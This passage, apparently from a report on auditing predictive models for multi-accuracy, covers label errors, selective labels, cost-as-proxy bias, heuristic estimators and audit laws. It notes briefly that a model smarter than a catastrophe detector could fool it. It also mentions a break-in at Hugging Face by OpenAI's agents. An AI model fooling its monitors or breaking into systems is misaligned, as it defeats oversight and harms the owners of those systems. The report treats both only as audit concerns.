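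This could have happened with the language model that judged pairs of answers. A judge that ignored length failed the length test because human reviewers preferred the longer answer 55% of the time. If the longer answers were no better and hurried reviewers picked them too often, that judge was right to ignore length, and the test would pass a judge that shared the reviewers' bias. Collecting more labels from the same reviewers would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong result.

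### Correcting the labels

Labelling mistakes can bias an audit even when they are random and equally common in every group. Suppose labellers get one label in ten wrong. In a group where 20% of cases have the outcome, they record it in 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%, of cases. In a group where half the cases have it, the recorded rate stays at 50%. A predictor that gives the true rates therefore seems to underestimate the risk in the first group.

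An auditor who knows the labellers' error rates can undo this. If labellers turn a share e₀ of true noes into yeses and a share e₁ of true yeses into noes, the true rate in a group is

(recorded rate − e₀)/(1 − e₀ − e₁).

In the example, this gives (0.26 − 0.10)/0.80, or 20%. The correction has to use the group's own error rates. If labellers judge one group more harshly than another, using the same rates for everyone gives the wrong correction.

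A more general remedy is to have experts relabel a random part of the file. For each test, the auditor averages c(x) times the recorded label minus the expert label, and adds the result to the test's value. This works for any pattern of bias, provided the experts are right. If the two sets of labels differ in 5% of cases, about 3,000 relabelled cases are enough to estimate the correction to within 0.02 for 1,000 tests, by Bernstein's inequality. The correction's margin of error adds to the audit's, so if each is 0.02, the total is 0.04.

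Without relabelling, the auditor knows only that no test's value can be off by more than the share of wrong labels. Bharti and colleagues similarly bound the error from using a proxy for group membership. If 5% of labels are wrong, a test's value could be off by up to 0.05, which is too much to check a tolerance of 0.02.

### Outcomes that exist only for some people

A lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. For example, loan officers might interview all applicants with short credit histories and approve those who make a good impression.

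| Applicants with short credit histories | Share | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40% | 10% |
| Refused | 60% | 30%, if they had received a loan |
| All | 100% | 22% |

A model that predicts 10% for everyone in this group passes an audit based on past loans. A model that predicts 22% is right about applicants as a whole, but it looks 12 percentage points too high on those who were approved. If the lender trusts the first model, drops the interviews and approves the whole group, defaults will be more than twice as common as the model predicts.

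The auditor's options depend on what the officers knew. If they used only the information in x, approved and refused applicants with the same x have the same risk. The approved loans then differ from all applications only in their mix of cases, and the auditor can reweight them as for any other change in the population. The auditor weights each approved loan by one divided by the chance of approval for its x. An approved applicant whose chance was 5% counts 20 times, so a few such people can dominate the result. If the lender never approves a certain kind of applicant, reweighting cannot replace the missing outcomes.

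In the example, the officers also used their impressions from the interviews, which the file doesn't contain. Reweighting then fails, and the data alone give only a range for the group's default rate, from 4% if every refused applicant would have repaid to 64% if all of them would have defaulted. The range is as wide as the share of applicants refused, so a lenient officer's cases can narrow it. If the lender assigns applicants to officers at random and one officer approves 80% of this group, the range shrinks to 20 percentage points.

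The lender can properly estimate the default rate among people it would otherwise refuse by approving a random sample of them. About 320 such loans would give the rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Nearly 100 of those loans would default, so the lender has to decide whether the estimate is worth the losses.

Outcomes can also be hidden because someone acted on the prediction. If nurses call every patient with a high predicted risk and the calls keep some of them from returning to hospital, an accurate model's predicted risks look too high. The auditor then needs outcomes from before the calls began, or from a randomly chosen group of patients that the nurses didn't call.

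### When the outcome stands in for something else

An accurate record can still measure the wrong outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people a year. The extra care was meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted each patient's costs for the following year. Its inputs came from insurance claims and did not include patients' race.

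The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. An auditor who used cost as the outcome would have found little wrong with the tool. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The tool failed when judged by illness. At the score where the hospital enrolled patients automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes and high blood pressure at the same score. This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. A tool that predicts cost correctly therefore underestimates how ill Black patients are.

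We can turn this comparison into a multi-accuracy test by converting each score into a prediction, the average number of conditions among all patients with that score. If 18% of patients at the enrolment score are Black, the prediction is about 4.0 conditions, which is 0.8 too low for Black patients and 0.2 too high for White patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients each predictor ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

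| Outcome used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three outcomes are defensible choices, and each predictor also did reasonably well on the other two. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubled from the first predictor to the last. Doctors who could overrule the original tool corrected little of its bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked randomly among patients with similar scores.

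The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict an index of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Some of this reduction was to be expected, because the new index included the kind of outcome that the researchers used to measure the bias. Counts of chronic conditions are imperfect too, because people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

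An auditor has to work out which outcome matters by asking what the decision is for, because no formula can determine it. When the answer is disputed, the auditor should test more than one outcome. Like other extra tests, testing more outcomes takes little additional data if every outcome is on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Quantities that are too costly to compute

Some outcomes are fully determined but hidden because they are too hard to compute. Finding the trillionth digit of a number, for instance, may take more computing power than anyone has. Mathematicians often estimate such quantities without proof. For example, about one in a billion whole numbers near e^1,000,000,000 is prime, so a trillion consecutive numbers in that range should include about 1,000 primes.

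*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) asks how a heuristic estimator should behave. This is an algorithm G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and returns a best guess, written G(Y | Π). Suppose Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on through √120. With no further information, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimate should be 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 should raise it to 90.5. After proofs for all 20 digits, the estimate should be the true value, 78.

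Their guiding principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. If it could tell that a further argument would raise its estimate, it should have raised the estimate already. For a smaller set of arguments Π′ contained in Π, this gives the condition

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

Before the estimator receives the proof about √101, its best guess of its later estimate should therefore be 90.

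Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with this condition. An estimator could satisfy it merely by recognising expressions that contain G and returning the required answer. The condition is also hard to use when searching for a good estimator, because even its simplest cases involve the estimator's own code. They therefore wanted an objective counterpart that replaces the outer G with an ordinary average over many similar problems, and they found one in multi-accuracy.

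Let D be a probability distribution over expressions. An estimator f is accurate with respect to a quantity X when

E[(Y − f(Y))X] = 0,

where E is the average over D. It is multi-accurate for a set S if this holds for every X in S. Christiano and colleagues call X a predictor, as statisticians call the inputs to a regression. It plays the part of a test function, and f plays the part of the audited predictor. If X is always 1, the condition requires the estimates to be right on average. If X is f itself, the errors must be uncorrelated with the estimates, a property that the paper calls self-accuracy.

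In a small example, Y is 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimator 3c₂ is right on average and self-accurate, but its error is 2c₁, so the test with c₁ gives 2 instead of 0.

Least-squares regression on the test functions produces an estimator that passes the tests. If the test of an estimator f with a function X gives a value other than zero, adding the right multiple of X to f lowers the mean squared error, as in the repair of a predictor. An estimator is therefore multi-accurate exactly when adding a weighted sum of the test functions cannot lower its mean squared error. Regression finds the weighted sum of the X's with the lowest squared error, so that sum is multi-accurate for all of them and also self-accurate. In the small example, regression on c₁ alone gives 2c₁, which passes the test with c₁ although it ignores c₂.

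### The permanent of a matrix

The paper's main example is the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is the sum of all products that take exactly one number from each row and each column. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The number of products grows very quickly with the size of the table, and researchers believe that no method is fast for all large tables.

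Three quick estimates leave out part of the rule. In the first, the rule applies only to the rows. In the second, it applies only to the columns, and in the third, to neither. Here n is the number of rows.

| Estimate | Formula | Value for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Row sum | n!/nⁿ × the product of the row sums | 10.5 |
| Column sum | n!/nⁿ × the product of the column sums | 12 |
| Matrix sum | n!/n²ⁿ × (the sum of all entries)ⁿ | 12.5 |

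To combine them, Christiano and colleagues use regression over tables whose entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For tables with two rows, their formula reduces to

row sum + column sum − matrix sum + ½,

which gives 10.5 in the example. This estimator is right on average, and its errors are uncorrelated with all three estimates.

But it can give impossible answers. For a table with a 4 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, the row-sum and column-sum estimates are 0 and the matrix-sum estimate is 2, so the combined estimate is −1.5. A table without negative entries can't have a negative permanent, and the true value here is 0.

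Another way to combine the estimates is row sum × column sum / matrix sum. This multiplies the matrix-sum estimate by one correction factor for the rows and one for the columns. It gives 10.08 for the first table and 0 for the second, and it is never negative when the entries aren't. But it is undefined when the entries add up to zero, and it isn't right on average or self-accurate over any natural distribution that Christiano and colleagues know of. So this sensible estimator fails the criterion, even though the regression meets it while giving absurd answers. The regression could be patched to return a fixed number for every table without negative entries, but then its answers for those tables wouldn't depend on any of the three estimates.

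### What the criterion lacks

Accuracy can also be too hard to achieve. In a second example, the paper estimates the average product of many correlated normal variables, which equals a sum over all ways of pairing them. Each quick estimate adds up only some of the pairings. Combining two such estimates by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share, which can be as hard as counting the solutions of a complicated logical formula. Sampling gives an approximate answer, but the paper's method becomes slow when the estimates are nearly redundant.

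Christiano and colleagues consider the choice of the distribution D perhaps the greatest limitation. Nothing about a particular sum of digits determines which other sums to group it with, and a different choice can change which estimators pass. This objection applies less to an audit of a lender, because the lender's applicants form a natural distribution. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original principle, and they have no replacement they find satisfactory.

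Auditors also face a practical obstacle similar to selective labels. They can compute exact permanents for small tables and test an estimator on those, but the results may not hold for the large tables where people need the estimator.

### Why neural networks?

Christiano and colleagues hope to use heuristic estimators to study neural networks, because observing a network's outputs has three limits. The network may behave differently on new kinds of input. People can measure some properties, such as truthfulness, only as far as they can tell true answers from false ones. Rare failures take very many samples to observe. Proofs would avoid the sampling problem, but they seem infeasible for large networks. A heuristic argument about a network's internal structure doesn't have to be certain, and no human has to understand all of it.

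Suppose a program C inspects the outputs of a model M and returns 1 for a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which C returns 1 only if three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe directly would take about 10^18 samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

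The same post sets a new standard for estimators, which should derive their answers from the structure of the computation, take no more time than sampling, and have an average squared error no larger than sampling's. The standard still averages over random problems, but it limits the size of the errors, whereas multi-accuracy only requires them to be uncorrelated with the test functions. The Alignment Research Center reports an algorithm that meets the standard for the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

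*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) goes further, for simple neural networks with random weights. Its method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates approximate averages, correlations and higher-order statistics for each layer in turn, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

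Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, and an estimator must account for that structure. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

A better estimator also wouldn't fix faulty labels. *Competing with sampling* acknowledges that any catastrophe detector built this way would be imperfect and that a model smarter than the detector could fool it. Even an exact figure for how often C returns 1 would leave out any catastrophes that C misses.

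## How would a multi-accuracy certificate fit audit rules?

A certificate states that a named version of a system passed an audit for a specified function class, tolerance, audit distribution and confidence level. Many people who rely on it, such as regulators and customers, will never see the data, so they need reasons to trust the auditor as well as the calculations.

Investors who read a company's accounts are in the same position, and *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) borrows its approach from financial auditing. Staff of BABL AI, which sells audits of hiring software, wrote the paper and acknowledge a business interest in such audits.

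### What certification adds to a test

The paper proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. The criteria must be public and specific enough for an auditor to decide from the evidence whether the system meets each one. Auditors need training and accreditation. The audit has five steps:

1. The auditor finds out how the system works and how the company uses it.
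2. The company submits evidence for each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
5. The system receives a certificate that records whether it passed or failed.

The company's evidence may reveal a reason to change the tests. In the paper's example, a company reports in its risk assessment that its hiring software lists candidates over several pages and that recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. The auditor who reads the assessment tells the colleague who checks the statistical analysis. In a multi-accuracy audit, that colleague could add an indicator for first-page candidates to the function class before computing any errors.

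The paper also allows companies to run the tests themselves and have the auditor review their work. This saves effort in large audits but makes rubber-stamping easier. It would save little effort for multi-accuracy, because a listed set of tests takes seconds to compute once the data exist. The auditor should draw the sample and run the tests.

Someone has to fix the audit criterion before anyone sees the results. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over the COMPAS risk scores. ProPublica objected that false positive rates differed by race, and the developer replied that the tool met a standard based on calibration across groups. Both sides used the same data, so the verdict depended on the choice of measure. For multi-accuracy, this means settling the function class, the tolerance and the definition of the outcome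 in advance, no matter who picks the tests.

Independence is harder to secure when the company pays the auditor. The BABL AI paper warns of "opinion shopping", where companies look for the most lenient auditor and auditors compete by making their audits easy to pass. A company could also secretly commission repeated audits until its model passes by chance. Suppose the model's largest violation is just above the tolerance, and each audit has a 5% chance of passing it. If the company commissions 14 audits on separate samples, it has about an even chance of at least one pass. To prevent this, companies should have to register every audit before it starts and publish every result.

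Other people must also be able to recheck the evidence, so the auditor should keep the list of tests, the code, a digest of the model file and the cases with their predictions and outcomes. Privacy law will usually prevent the auditor from publishing the cases, but a second auditor could repeat the calculation.

A multi-accuracy audit needs a result for undecided cases, besides "pass" and "fail". Financial auditors can issue a "disclaimer of opinion" explaining why they can't reach a conclusion. Without an equivalent, an auditor would be under pressure to count an undecided result as a pass.

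A failed audit also has to have consequences. A regulator could forbid use of the model until the developer repairs it, or a bank's contract could let the bank return the model to the vendor. In either case the auditor should publish the witness, so that people in the affected group learn about the error.

### Three laws in late 2026

A multi-accuracy pass would not be enough to comply with any of these laws, but it could supplement all three.

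| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement | Outcome data for an auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Enforced since July 2023 | Published ratios of selection rates | None required |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 | Appropriate accuracy, data checked for bias | Authorities can demand test data |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Notices, explanations and human review | None required |

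#### New York City

New York City law allows employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues still listed this law among current audit requirements.

The audit measures impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 30% of male applicants and 21% of female applicants get an interview, the ratio for women is 0.70. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* points out that a tool doesn't have to pass the audit to be used legally.

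Impact ratios are a form of statistical parity, so they don't measure whether the predictions are right. A tool that exactly predicted each applicant's chance of completing a training programme would pass every multi-accuracy test. But its impact ratio for women would be below 1 if a smaller share of women than men scored above the cut-off.

Improving one measure can worsen the other. If the vendor raised every woman's score by 0.10 to improve the ratio, and half the applicants were women, the test for women would have a value of 0.05 and the tool would fail at a tolerance of 0.02. Such an adjustment may also be illegal, because the federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. The same ban could rule out a multi-accuracy repair that uses these attributes, though not an audit that only measures errors.

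The law's audit uses records of who applied, who was selected and which groups they belong to. It doesn't require data on how well people did the job, and no such data exists for rejected applicants. An employer could volunteer this data for the people it hired, but auditors would still learn little about the other applicants.

#### The European Union

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare the accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Article 10 requires providers to use suitable data and examine it for possible bias.

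These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses covered by that date. AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

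A provider could declare multi-accuracy results as one of its accuracy metrics, and the group tests would help show that it had looked for bias. The Act also requires much that the audit doesn't cover, such as cybersecurity, documentation and human oversight, and it doesn't set a number for "appropriate" accuracy. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) notes that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. A standard could specify a function class and a tolerance, but until one does, a provider that passes at a tolerance of 0.02 can't know whether that is good enough.

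The audit doesn't conflict with the Act, but testing a predictor on groups such as ethnic minorities requires sensitive data, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for some processing to detect bias, which should make these tests easier.

An outside audit would often go beyond what the Act demands, because Article 43 lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit models, assess their own compliance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) overstates the role of notified bodies, independent organisations designated by EU member states, when it describes them as external auditors for a wide range of high-risk systems.

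Auditors can get only some outcome data. The Act requires logs, but a log of predictions needn't record who later repaid a loan. Authorities can demand the provider's training and test data, which do include outcomes. However, the provider has already fitted or tuned the model on some of these cases, so an auditor would still need fresh ones. A private auditor has to negotiate for any of this data.

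#### Colorado

Colorado has moved away from directly regulating discrimination by algorithms. Scace (2026) explains in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that the state's 2024 AI act would have required companies to take steps to prevent such discrimination, but the act never took effect. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave its start date as 1 January 2027 in *A view from DC*.

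The new law, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, doesn't require an audit, an accuracy test or a bias test. Instead, anyone refused a loan or a job with the help of an automated system must receive a plain-language explanation within 30 days. They can correct wrong personal data, but not scores or predictions, and can ask for a human review to the extent commercially reasonable. If a model overestimates the risk of a whole group, a member whose data are accurate can only ask for the review.

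Multi-accuracy results could still be useful under this law. Developers must tell the companies that use their systems about known limitations and risks, which would normally include any group for which a model fails an audit. But developers only have to disclose what they know, which gives them a reason not to look for such failures. The law also requires developers to keep version identifiers and changelogs for at least three years, and people who receive an adverse decision can ask which version was used. They could then check whether a certificate covers that version.

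Complying with the law is no defence against a discrimination claim, and a voluntary certificate wouldn't be one either, though a court might accept it as evidence. Enforcement may also be lenient at first. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, quotes the state's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objects that this plan doesn't bind the attorney general and wants a fixed grace period.

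### Evaluators inside AI companies

Some AI companies have begun giving outside evaluators far more access than a multi-accuracy audit needs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

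In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or study AI models. Each organisation has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

With enough access, embedded evaluators can investigate what the outputs don't reveal, such as how training changed a model, how the company uses it internally before release, or whether staff knew about a fault. They could also check claims that the auditor of a credit model usually has to take on trust: that the deployed version is the audited one, that nobody removed awkward cases from the file, and that the developer didn't train on the audit cases.

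Embedded evaluators lose some independence because they are there by agreement, and they may hesitate to publish criticism that could end their access. Anthropic compares METR's staff to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government and a bank can't send them away. On the other hand, the law may not require any outside scrutiny. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, which covers only narrowly defined incidents.

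Embedded evaluation also reaches few systems, because a handful of organisations can't place staff in every bank, hospital and software vendor that uses a predictive model. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small number of embedded evaluators with a large body of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. They recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit. Whatever the outcome of the wider dispute over black-box access, the most useful rule for multi-accuracy would entitle auditors to a random sample of predictions with outcomes and state how large the sample must be.

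### A certificate for a credit model

Suppose a European bank wants a certificate for a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on personal loans, and that one borrower in ten defaults. The entries below are invented, but the margin of error is the one Bernstein's inequality gives when the auditor estimates the variances from the sample.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System version | Personal-loan default model 4.2, with a digest of the model file |
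| Audit distribution | Personal loans of €1,000 to €20,000 that the bank paid out from January to June 2025 |
| Sample | 100,000 of these loans, which the auditor drew at random after the bank had fixed version 4.2 |
| Source of outcomes | The bank's payment records. Default means a payment at least 90 days late within 12 months. The auditor checked 1,500 accounts against incoming payments and found no errors |
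| Function class | 243 groups defined by up to three of sex, age band, urban or rural address, type of employment and previous borrowing, plus the constant function |
| Tolerance | 0.01 |
| Confidence level | 95% for all 244 tests together |
| Search method | None needed, because the auditor computed every test |
| Result | Pass. The largest sample average was 0.003 in absolute value, with a margin of at most 0.005 |
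| Date of issue | 1 December 2026 |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or the release of a new version if that comes first |

The certificate could then make this claim:

> We tested version 4.2 on personal loans that the bank paid out from January to June 2025. We conclude with 95% confidence that, in each of the 243 listed groups and overall, the number of defaults the model predicted differed from the number the bank recorded by at most one per 100 loans in the whole population.

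The claim covers only loans the bank paid out, since nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. It refers to recorded defaults because a check of 1,500 accounts can't rule out a few wrong records. When the check finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 0.2% of records are wrong. The confidence level means a model with a violation above the tolerance would pass such an audit at most 5% of the time.

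Readers are most likely to miss the phrase "per 100 loans in the whole population." In a group that makes up a tenth of borrowers, a tolerance of 0.01 allows a mean error of ten percentage points, as large as the default rate. The auditor should therefore attach a list of each group's size, mean error and margin. For a group with 3,000 loans in the sample and a default rate of 10%, the margin is about four percentage points, which is far more informative than the tolerance.

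The certificate shouldn't describe the model as "fair" or "unbiased", since the auditor tested neither. It also shouldn't describe the model as good at predicting risk, because a model that predicts 10% for everyone could pass. If the function class had been too large to check in full and the auditor had used a heuristic search, they could certify only that the search found no violation.

The certificate is valid for only a short time because the loans were already 17 to 23 months old when the auditor issued it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that the data drifts after deployment and that true outcomes may be missing, and they argue for continuous monitoring. The auditor should suspend the certificate early if monthly checks show that predicted and recorded defaults diverge.

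A small update doesn't require a full audit. In this example, the largest sample average plus the margin is 0.008, so no test value should exceed that. The auditor can therefore certify an update without new outcomes if it moves the predictions for the same loans by less than 0.002 on average. After a larger change, the bank has to supply a fresh sample.
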